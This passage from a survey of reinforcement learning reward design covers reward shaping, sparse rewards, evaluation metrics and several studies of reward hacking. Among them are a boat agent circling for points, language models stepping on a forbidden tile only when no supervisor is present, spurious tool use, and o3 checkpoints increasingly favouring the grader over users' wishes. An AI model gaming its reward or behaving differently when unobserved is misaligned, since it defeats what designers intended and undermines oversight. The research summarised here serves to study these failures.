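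For tasks with obstacles, ordinary states and goals, Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy does better at either reaching the goal early or avoiding obstacles without doing worse at the other. The rule also removes the incentive to end an episode by hitting an obstacle, because it requires that doing so give a lower return than wandering forever.

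Ranking the outcomes correctly doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 reward functions for a small grid, each giving lava a lower reward than ordinary cells and ordinary cells a lower reward than the goal. Of these, 90.5% led to policies that were worse in this sense than some other policy.

The ordering can also be too strict. If the only route to the goal passes through a lower tier, the agent does better by never leaving its current tier. The designer has to choose tiers that the agent can climb without going back down.

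In one test, an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, with tiers set by the number of flags collected. Q-learning was faster with Tiered Reward than with a step penalty of 1 and a goal reward of 1. It was slower by orders of magnitude when the tier rewards were used as a potential on top of that penalty. Because these potentials are negative, discounting gives the agent extra reward for moving within a tier. At γ = 0.9, a step between two states with a potential of −11.1 earns +1.11, which is more than the step penalty of 1. Actions the agent has tried can then look better than untried ones. Starting all estimates very high reduced this problem, but Tiered Reward was still the fastest.

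Tiered Reward also worked with PPO in three small worlds that the agent saw as images. Adding tiers didn't always help, because rewards grow quickly from tier to tier and the researchers had to fit them into the range from −1 to 0. This left the upper tiers' rewards only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵ below zero. In a world of four rooms, results got steadily worse with more than five tiers.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

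In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied tasks with a required subgoal that gives no reward. In their main test, four agents had to cross a grid with colored laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own color so the others can pass, but a beam of another color kills it. The agents earned 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit and lost 1 for dying. They earned nothing for getting past a laser, even though they had to do so to finish.

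Two of the five training methods, MASER and HAVEN, are supposed to find useful subgoals by themselves. Neither did better than VDN, a simpler method, but both completed the task once the researchers rewarded the crossings. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that these methods can only find subgoals that already lead to reward, which would make them least useful on the tasks where designers most need them.

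They then used potential-based shaping on a smaller map to reward each agent the first time it crossed each laser. VDN learned much faster with this reward. Delaying the reward by one to four steps made the results progressively worse, even though the agents received rewards just as often.

Reward frequency is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In another small world, Molinghen and Lenaerts removed up to four transitions that gave no reward. This increased the share of transitions that gave a reward, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

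### Paying a video model to look again

For a language model, a subgoal might be a useful action such as looking something up. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model starts with a few frames. In each turn, it can request more frames from part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. The researchers used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and tried adding several bonuses.

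| Bonus | For any answer | For correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for looking up a frame number | The model repeated one lookup and then guessed | Training succeeded |
| 0.2 per extra turn, up to 0.6 | Training collapsed around step 270 | Training collapsed around step 170 |

A bonus for every extra turn initially made the model take more turns, as intended. Its reasoning then broke down, and it ended up taking few turns and answering at random. This happened even when the bonus required a correct answer. Dong and colleagues' length bonus had worked under the same condition, so requiring a correct answer isn't always a sufficient safeguard.

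He and colleagues blame the difficulty of training over many turns, which the turn bonus made worse by encouraging longer attempts. The successful bonus also required only a single lookup, whereas the turn bonus was largest for three extra turns, even when the first frames contained the answer.

Even the successful bonus sometimes rewarded the model for looking up the frame number of one moment and then requesting frames from a different part of the video. The researchers therefore gave no reward to attempts in which the model repeated an identical action, ignored the frame number it had just looked up, or contradicted its stated reasoning. This also improved accuracy.

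The researchers also dropped the usual reward for correct formatting because it had created a version of the quitting problem. Each action risked a formatting error that would lose the whole reward, and guessing immediately earned the formatting reward safely, so the model soon stopped requesting frames.

### Sparse and dense rewards in network defense

Designers often add many small rewards because a single reward for success is too rare. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, tested whether this helps agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained agents with PPO in a simple simulator with 2 to 50 machines and in MiniCAGE, a more realistic network of 13 machines. Each setting had 25 training runs. The table shows the average number of compromised machines, so lower is better. In MiniCAGE, the conditions for the sparse rewards were slightly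 different.

| Reward per step | Simple simulator | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Detailed penalties for machines and actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested |
| −1 only if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |

In the simple simulator, agents with the sparse positive rewards did far better than those with dense rewards. Bias toward the wrong goal doesn't easily explain this, because the dense reward of −1 per compromised machine is close to the measure Bates and colleagues used to judge the agents. Reward scale may have contributed, since the dense penalty could reach −50 per step in the largest network and the researchers used default training settings throughout. After further tests, they attributed the benefit to the sparsity of the reward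 and not to its sign.

The sparse positive reward had a small advantage in MiniCAGE. Agents trained with it kept attackers away from important machines more often, but attackers disrupted the main server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 with the standard dense reward. In the worst 5% of cases, these agents also left more machines compromised, 3.11 compared with 2.02.

These results don't show that sparse rewards are good for hard exploration, because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent receives the positive reward from the beginning and has to learn to keep it. The reward that the agent receives only when every machine is compromised becomes rarer as the agent improves, so the agent has less to learn from.

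### Which kind of sparsity slows learning

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish spatial sparsity, where few sequences of actions earn a reward, from temporal sparsity, where the reward arrives only at the end. They separated the effects of the two in a model they could solve mathematically, in which an agent chooses a series of movements and its reward depends mostly on how close it ends up to a target.

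When the target is small and far from where the agent initially ends up, the average policy-gradient update is tiny. The learning time grows roughly in proportion to

exp(E / 2) / E

where E is the square of the initial distance, measured in target widths. The width includes the spread from the agent's random exploration. An agent that starts six widths away takes almost 9,000 times as long to learn as one that starts four widths away. The learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent has to aim.

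Splitting the movement into more steps doesn't cause this slowdown. The agent first learns to reach the target, then takes some extra time to find the most efficient path. Much of the difficulty in Deep Sea is spatial in this sense, because only one of the 2ᴺ possible action sequences reaches the reward, but adding steps there also makes success rarer. In Vastola and Rajan's model, the movements add up, so one bad step doesn't ruin the attempt.

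If the agent explores widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially. Starting six widths away then takes only about three times as long as starting four widths away. But the ideal amount of exploration depends on where the target is, which a real agent doesn't know. Variation between episodes can produce a similar effect without a planned schedule, because the agent's response to it temporarily spreads out its attempts.

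The model leaves out feedback during an episode, and each step has its own parameters. In the laser task, where agents react to what they see, a delay of only a few steps slowed learning. Delay can therefore matter in practice, even though it doesn't cause the exponential slowdown in this model.

### How experts choose rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design rewards for a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners.

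A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have worked with every available algorithm. Yet 97% of the participants added other rewards, and the final reward functions of 53% made the wrong behavior optimal in at least one layout. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, considering it a state between the best and the worst. This made it optimal for the agent to stay at the water and keep drinking.

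83% of participants rated how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Even a modest-seeming rating of 0.3 adds up, because an agent that stays at the water can collect it on most of the 200 steps in an episode. The mistake was also easy to miss, because 83% of the reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, while only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

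Designing a reward by trial and error can also overfit it to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants whose designs the researchers could check for this, 15 had rejected a reward function that, with at least one of three standard algorithms, did much better than the one they finally chose.

Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were barely correlated (0.07). One function gave the agent a reward of −1 on each step when it was hungry or thirsty, much like a step penalty. Over a full training run, the agent spent about 94,300 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 but only about 12,600 at γ = 0.99. Booth and colleagues note that Sowerby and colleagues tested their designs mostly with one Q-learning algorithm and fixed settings, so the rewards that led to the fastest learning in those tests may not do so with other algorithms or settings.

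## When the cheap strategy exploits the reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

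The agent was *exploiting* its reward function, which means earning reward without doing what the designer wanted. The bicycle agent that rode in circles did the same. Exploits are often easy strategies, since circling in a lagoon takes much less skill than racing a whole course.

### Two causes of an exploit

An agent may learn an exploit because the exploit is the best policy under the reward function, or only because the agent found it first. A designer can tell which by comparing how much reward the exploit and the intended behavior earn. If the agent has never produced the intended behavior, the designer can measure the reward a human demonstration of it earns.

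OpenAI reports that in *CoastRunners*, circling the lagoon scored higher than completing the course in the normal way ever could. The exploit was therefore the better policy, and an agent that explored better would only have found it sooner. The designer has to change the reward, for example by adding a bonus for finishing. The bonus has to exceed the difference in points between circling and racing, which is about 20% of a human score if human players are a fair guide to what racing scores. Racing would then be the better policy, but an agent early in training would still find the lagoon long before it could finish a race.

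When an agent learns an exploit only because it found it first, the reward function already favors the intended behavior, but the agent hasn't tried it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates. A larger reward alone won't help, so the designer has to change how the agent explores or where it starts.

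OpenAI suggested three remedies at the time: learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Demonstrations can help with both causes, because they show the agent the intended behavior and don't depend on the game's score. Inferring a reward is riskier. In OpenAI's example, an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road wrongly concludes that leaving the road matters little in a game where the stakes are higher.

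### Language models in small grid worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied exploits in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017 that they adapted for language models. In some of these worlds, the agent trains on an *observed* reward while the researchers also record a *hidden* score for how well it did what the designer intended. Two of them are:

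- **Boat Race:** the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designer wants it to complete laps, but it can also step back and forth over one arrow.
- **Absent Supervisor:** a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward includes a penalty for this only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it.

Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid as text and listed the available actions, but didn't mention the goal or the rewards. Training raised the observed reward much more than the hidden score. Before training, all four models scored near the floor, with no comparable gap between the two.

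| World and model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion parameters | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking without this training | 24 | 48 |

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the exploits to an unusual kind of poor exploration. Unlike an agent that acts at random, these models could read the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so they rarely tried anything else. GRPO then compared attempts that nearly all used the same strategy.

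This explanation fits some of the results better than others. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward of 40 is about the maximum, by the researchers' rough estimate, so the model must usually have avoided the forbidden tile when the supervisor was present. Its hidden score was lower because it took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. That is the best policy under the observed reward, so better exploration wouldn't close the gap. The 7-billion-parameter model could have gained from better exploration, since its observed reward was about 15 points lower.

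In Boat Race, completing laps, the intended strategy, earns nearly the same observed reward as going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, earned 24 by completing laps, while the trained models earned 22 by going back and forth. If the episodes were equally long, a model learning to complete laps would have to earn about 92% of what the larger model did before laps became the better choice, so finding the intended strategy once would not have been enough.

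Island Navigation is the clearest case of training learning an exploit only because it found the exploit before a better strategy. The observed reward and the hidden score are the same in this task, and the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. Both the goal and the water end the episode, and the smaller models mistook the water for the goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so walking straight into the water scored better than wandering for a long time, and GRPO reinforced it. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach it, but the result didn't hold across runs.

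Çağatan and Zhao tried training with GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares individual actions taken from the same state, but it made no difference in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation. Comparing individual actions can't give the safe route any credit if no attempt takes it. They also tried a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but settled on the shortcut once it had found it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two didn't help either.

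An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 did not remove the exploits, and a weight of 0.1 made the models' output incoherent. To find another route, the model has to stick with an unusual choice for many steps, and making its tokens more random doesn't help it do that.

The models may not have known what the designer wanted. To test this, the researchers told an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, just over half of the way to the 48 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached without being told, so the missing instruction explains a good part of that model's failure. The researchers didn't repeat the training runs with the goal stated, and they stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor before they had fully converged.

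### Learning to use a tool for the wrong reason

Some exploits don't show up until the task changes. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. In each training run, they added a cue, such as a label that looked like a web index entry, to every question of one kind. The cues contained no information about the answer, and the question alone was enough to determine which tool to use.

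After 30 GRPO updates, the researchers gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue it had seen on factual questions. The table shows how often the model searched the web, which doesn't help with these problems. The training problems come from DeepMath, and GSM8K is the set of simpler word problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
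|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Instruction on answer format | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

With the web index label, the model answered 83.0% of the GSM8K problems correctly when the cue was present and 84.4% when it was absent, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches.

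The opposite experiment produced no clear shortcut. When Yang and colleagues added programming cues to the mathematics problems, the model didn't start running much more Python on factual questions. They connect this to how well the model had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

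They then swapped the cues. Search-related cues on mathematics problems still produced no shortcut. Programming cues on factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. In these experiments, a strong shortcut formed only when the model had learned to use the tool well and the cue suggested that tool.

The policy-gradient update probably explains this. When searching makes a correct answer more likely, attempts that include a search get a positive advantage on average, so training makes searching more likely given everything in the prompt, including the cue. If a tool doesn't help the model, no such update links the tool to the cue. But the two tasks differ in more than how well the model learned them, and Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once. A stronger test would continue the mathematics training until Python clearly helped, then check whether the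 programming cues had started to work.

During training, a model that searches because of the answer-format cue gets the same reward as one that searches because the question is factual. Changing the training questions can separate these two strategies, but exploring more on the same questions can't. When 80% of the training examples with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect.

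Yang and colleagues also tried changing the reward to penalize unnecessary tool calls. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 for each one that wasn't. A correct answer earned 1, so two unnecessary calls cancelled that reward. Necessary calls earned no bonus, so the agent had no reason to make extra ones. With this penalty, no cue raised the search rate on mathematics problems by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K with the web index label rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

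The penalty could discourage useful calls if the judge makes mistakes. If a search raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, it is still worth making unless the judge wrongly penalizes it more than 60% of the time. For an agent early in training whose searches add only 2 points, the limit is 4%. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect on mathematics problems, where searching is unnecessary, so their results don't show whether it also reduced useful searches on factual questions.

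### Habits that pay a little everywhere

In the tool experiments, a habit learned on factual questions carried over to mathematics. A 2026 essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to study when a much more general habit might spread in this way. Its example is *reward-seeking*, the habit of reasoning about how to get a high reward and acting on that reasoning. A model can score well without this habit. In the extreme case, it could memorize good actions for every training task.

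The toy model resembles the earlier choice-and-skill model. In each environment, the agent either reasons about reward or relies on a *local skill*, which works there but may not help elsewhere. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. Puria (2026) summarizes the idea in *Puria's Shortform*: a highly rewarded behavior becomes more skillful and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations.

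Reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in a single environment if it improves faster, or if it starts out more effective and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. With many environments, reward-seeking has another advantage if practicing it in one environment also improves it in the others.

As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the general habit adds 0.1 to the average reward in every environment until the agent has practiced there for 1,000 updates, after which the local skill is just as good. With N environments and equal time on each, the local skills take 1,000 × N updates to catch up. The agent practices the habit in all of those updates because it is the same in every environment.

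If the agent uses the habit with a small probability q, the softmax rule with a step size of 1 raises the habit's score by about 0.1 × q per update. This lowers 1/q by about 0.1 each time, or by 100 × N before the advantage disappears. The habit therefore becomes common if

100 × N > 1/q₀

where q₀ is its starting probability. A habit that starts at 1% needs about one environment, one that starts at 0.1% needs about 10, and one that starts at 0.01% needs about 100. If the agent had to learn the habit separately in each environment, N would cancel out and adding environments wouldn't help.

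On a graph with logarithmic scales, this boundary is a straight line. *Physics of RL* finds a roughly straight boundary in simulations, including some in which environments differ and learning carries over more between similar ones. The result requires that reward-seeking is more effective on average than the local skills and carries over at least as well.

Those are large assumptions, and the essay acknowledges other unrealistic ones. The model sorts every attempt into two types, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, and adds up the benefits from different environments. It also assumes that improving a local skill doesn't help an agent that is reasoning about reward. In practice it probably would, which would make reward-seeking easier to learn. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort needed to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward works only when the agent already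 has the local skill, that reasoning may not be worth learning. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. By the same mathematics, varied training should also help general skills that designers want.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that could do equally well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. If two motivations earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends on its starting probabilities and chance, as in Geodesic's toy models.

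*Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory on small language models. Researchers would fine-tune a model so that it sometimes reasons about reward, and choose environments where this helps. They would then train it on one environment at a time and measure how much the habit and the skills carry over to the others. Finally, they would train it on larger sets of environments and check whether the habit still takes over when it starts at a lower probability, as the theory predicts.

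Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026 with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more formal framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. It quantifies how training pressures make a model's traits more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training setups. To directly test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, researchers would need to train the same model once on few environments and once on many, with the same total compute each time.

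Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking can grow during a large training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. All four came from the same run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of varied environments from that of longer training.

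## What average training metrics hide

An agent's average reward doesn't show which behavior earned it, and the average can rise while the agent loses a strategy. Suppose an agent trains on 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. At first it succeeds in 60% of its attempts at the easy tasks and 10% at the hard ones, an average of 50%. Later, the rates are 85% and 0%. The average has risen to 68%, although the agent no longer succeeds at any of the hard tasks.

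People use such averages to choose which saved copy of the agent (a *checkpoint*) to keep, when to stop a run and how to weight the rewards. These decisions can eliminate hard strategies that training would have kept. An earlier checkpoint with rates of 70% and 30% would average only 62%, so anyone choosing the highest average would discard it. That choice is hard to undo if the remaining checkpoint never succeeds with the hard strategy. When an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts, 57% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts contain a success, but at 0% none do, so further training has nothing to reinforce.

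The same happens with reward weights. A change of one percentage point on the easy tasks moves the average as much as a change of four points on the hard ones. If a new weight lowers performance on the easy tasks by 5 points, it has to raise performance on the hard ones by more than 20 points for the average to improve.

Stopping a comparison early also favors methods that learn easy tasks quickly, even if other methods later overtake them. *HERAKLES* (2025) presents an agent that gradually turns goals it has mastered into reusable skills. In the survival game Crafter, competing methods improved faster at first but leveled off after mastering the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving and reached harder ones.

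### Averages across tasks

Replacing the mean with another summary statistic doesn't always help. The table shows several summaries of the 100 tasks above, assuming all tasks of the same kind have the same success rate.

| Summary | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 68% |
| Median | 60% | 85% |
| Interquartile mean | 60% | 85% |
| Crafter score | 42.3 | 34.3 |
| Share of tasks with a success rate above 5% | 100% | 80% |

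The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it because a few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, while the median doesn't change even if nearly half the tasks score zero. But when the hard tasks make up only a fifth of the total, the interquartile mean drops all of them. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of results above each possible score. The last row of the table is one point on such a plot, and it shows the loss.

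The Crafter score comes from Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. If sᵢ is the success rate on task i in percent, the score is

exp( average of ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Going from 0% to 1% on one task raises the score as much as going from 49% to 99% on another. But the score is still an average, and it would have risen to 49.5 if success on the hard tasks had fallen to 5% instead of zero. Both kinds of summary remain in use. For example, *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the Crafter score for Crafter and the interquartile mean for a set of other games.

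### Averages across training runs

Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can learn different strategies, because the seed determines the initial weights and the random choices during training. Suppose 30% of runs learn a hard strategy with a return of 1 and the rest learn an easy one with a return of 0.3. The average return is 0.51, which doesn't match the return of any run. In about 17% of experiments with five runs, no run learns the hard strategy, so the method appears unable to learn it.

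Agarwal and colleagues measured how much chance affects results by training each of five methods 100 times on 26 Atari games. Published results typically came from 3 to 10 runs, but researchers would have needed about 50 to 100 for a reliable median score.

Some researchers recommend calculating a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the runs. This helps only if the sample includes both runs that settled on the easy strategy and runs that found the harder one. If all five runs settled on the easy strategy and earned 0.3, resampling them gives an interval of zero width. When the sample does include both, plotting every run separately is more informative than plotting each task's average, because the plot shows two groups of runs instead of one middling result.

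Reporting the best run creates the opposite problem. In the example, the best of five runs has an 83% chance of using the hard strategy, even though most runs don't use it. Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported the best score during training or across runs, which inflated results by more than the real differences between methods.

An average over several training runs can also suggest behavior that no single agent shows. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in the dungeon game *NetHack*. One earlier method favored one branch of the dungeon or the other depending on the seed, so its average visit rates could make it look as if each agent explored both.

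### Rewards added together

Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point it gains or loses. Hafner compared PPO with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Rainbow had the higher average return, 5.0 against 4.2, but PPO had the higher Crafter score, 4.6 against 4.3. Returns varied enough across runs that Rainbow's higher average could be due to chance. The success rates for each achievement are more informative, because they show that both agents learned to find food and water but PPO also occasionally collected coal and made stone tools.

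In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained PPO on Crafter for much longer. The second column shows the average of the success rates they list for all 22 achievements.

| Training steps | Average | Collect a diamond | Eat a grown plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 79% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 87% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 92% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
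| 100 billion | 94% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

Naderi and colleagues used the checkpoint at 10 billion steps for their main experiments because improvement was slowing by then. Over the next 90 billion steps, the average rose by only 2 points, but the success rate for eating a plant more than doubled. Each row comes from a single training update, so the rates are noisy. The 10-billion-step agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 separate episodes.

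In 69% of those episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode without a penalty, whereas it loses reward as its health falls from starvation or combat. This is another case of an agent quitting to avoid penalties. Even among episodes in which it hadn't collected a diamond, it walked into lava in 64%. With an added penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and did significantly better at both of the hardest achievements, though Naderi and colleagues trained only one agent with each reward.

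Matthews and colleagues knew of no artificial agent that had ever won *NetHack*, so researchers need a measure of partial progress, but they disagree about which to use. The in-game score rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper into the dungeon. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that raised this score while neglecting the progress it was supposed to represent. Many stayed on the easy early levels and killed the monsters that kept appearing there.

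ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that NetHack's score has no upper limit, so an agent that maximized it would never finish the game. Human players, by contrast, often kill as few monsters as they can to avoid attracting stronger ones. Instead of the score, the BALROG test suite uses records of human games to estimate how likely a player at the same depth and experience level as the agent is to win. According to the blog post, this is a good way to evaluate agents but too sparse a reward for training them. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains on the game's score and reports BALROG's estimate as its main measure of progress.

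The blog post proposes rewarding the agent for each new map tile it sees. Agents trained with this reward went deeper, and because the map is finite, they can't collect it forever on one level. But until an agent can explore the whole dungeon, it can earn the same reward by searching early levels thoroughly or by going deeper, so Matthews and colleagues also report how often their agents reached particular places.

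### Averages across attempts

Researchers usually score language models by pass@1, which allows one attempt at each problem, or by pass@k, which allows k attempts. The table compares the two for one problem, assuming the attempts are independent.

| pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 81.5% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

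In the example with 100 tasks, pass@1 rises from 50% to 68% while pass@16 falls from 96% to 80%. Pass@k is therefore the better measure of whether a model can still produce a rare strategy, and pass@1 of whether it does so reliably. At large k, pass@k barely distinguishes a 1% success rate from a 10% one. Guessing also raises pass@k, since 16 random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time.

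Training a model to maximize pass@k can lower its pass@1. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1*, trace this to how the pass@k objective weights problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the gradient of that is the ordinary gradient of p multiplied by

k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

Training on pass@k weights each question's gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate on that question. For k = 10, this weight is about 3.9 at a success rate of 10% and about 0.0000002 at 86%. Barakat and colleagues give an example with two questions at these success rates that look almost the same to the model but need opposite answers. One large training step on pass@10 raises the average pass@10 of the two questions from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers their average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

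This is interference between tasks again, but now the hard problem dominates the update and performance on the easy one drops. If their gradients don't conflict, extra weight on hard problems may not lower pass@1. As in the POPE experiments, extra weight doesn't help with a problem on which every attempt fails.

Barakat and colleagues then looked for the conflict in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using problems from MATH. In both models, the gradient for pass@k pointed against the gradient for pass@1. They left out problems of medium difficulty and measured gradients only in the last hidden layer. They didn't train the models, but they cite earlier work in which training on pass@k lowered pass@1.

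### Reasoning that stops depending on the question

Researchers often monitor a language model's entropy during training, along with its reward, to check that its reasoning stays varied. But entropy can stay high when the wording changes from one attempt to the next, even if the reasoning would fit any question equally well. *RAGEN-2*, published in April 2026, calls this *template collapse*. It differs from the reasoning collapse that Dong and colleagues saw, in which the model mostly stopped reasoning.

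If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for a single input, which is what the usual entropy metrics estimate. I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input it came from. The researchers estimate it by checking how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch. Reasoning that depends on the input should be most likely under its own prompt. If the model ignores the prompts in a batch of 64, the right prompt comes first only about 1.6% of the time.

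During training, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure correlated with success at +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Some runs had nearly perfect formatting but low mutual information, so checking the output format could not replace measuring mutual information.

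A correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, and in one experiment success and mutual information moved in opposite directions. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, training on only the best and worst attempts at each prompt raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to prompts whose attempts all earn similar rewards. On these prompts, the task reward produces only a weak update, while the entropy bonus and the penalty for drifting from the original model stay just as strong and don't depend on the prompt. The proposed fix is to train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. With PPO, this raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, the average also rose, but performance fell on one task.

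On hard-exploration tasks, the filter may discard the rare successes that matter most. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group with one success in 16 attempts has less than a quarter of the reward variance of a group with eight, so the filter is more likely to drop it. *RAGEN-2* itself warns that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration.

### Collapse in multi-step tool use

The average reward sometimes reveals a failure but suggests the wrong cause. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (June 2026) trained two small Qwen models to complete tasks requiring several tool calls. With GRPO alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the test tasks fell from 3.5% to zero. Its training reward dropped suddenly, and a measure of its drift from the original model jumped and stayed high.

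The researchers sorted the model's outputs into valid tool calls, normal text, text with stray formatting markers, and nearly empty outputs. Early in training, nearly all outputs were valid tool calls or normal text. Stray markers then became more common, and eventually the model mostly wrote the marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the one that ends its turn.

On a second test, the collapsed model scored zero in the tool format used in training, down from 31.6% before training. In a different format, it scored 24.75%, down from 26.0%. It had therefore kept much of its ability to use tools but could no longer apply it in the training format. The model solved no multi-turn tasks in the different format before or after training, so the test doesn't show whether any skill at longer tasks survived.

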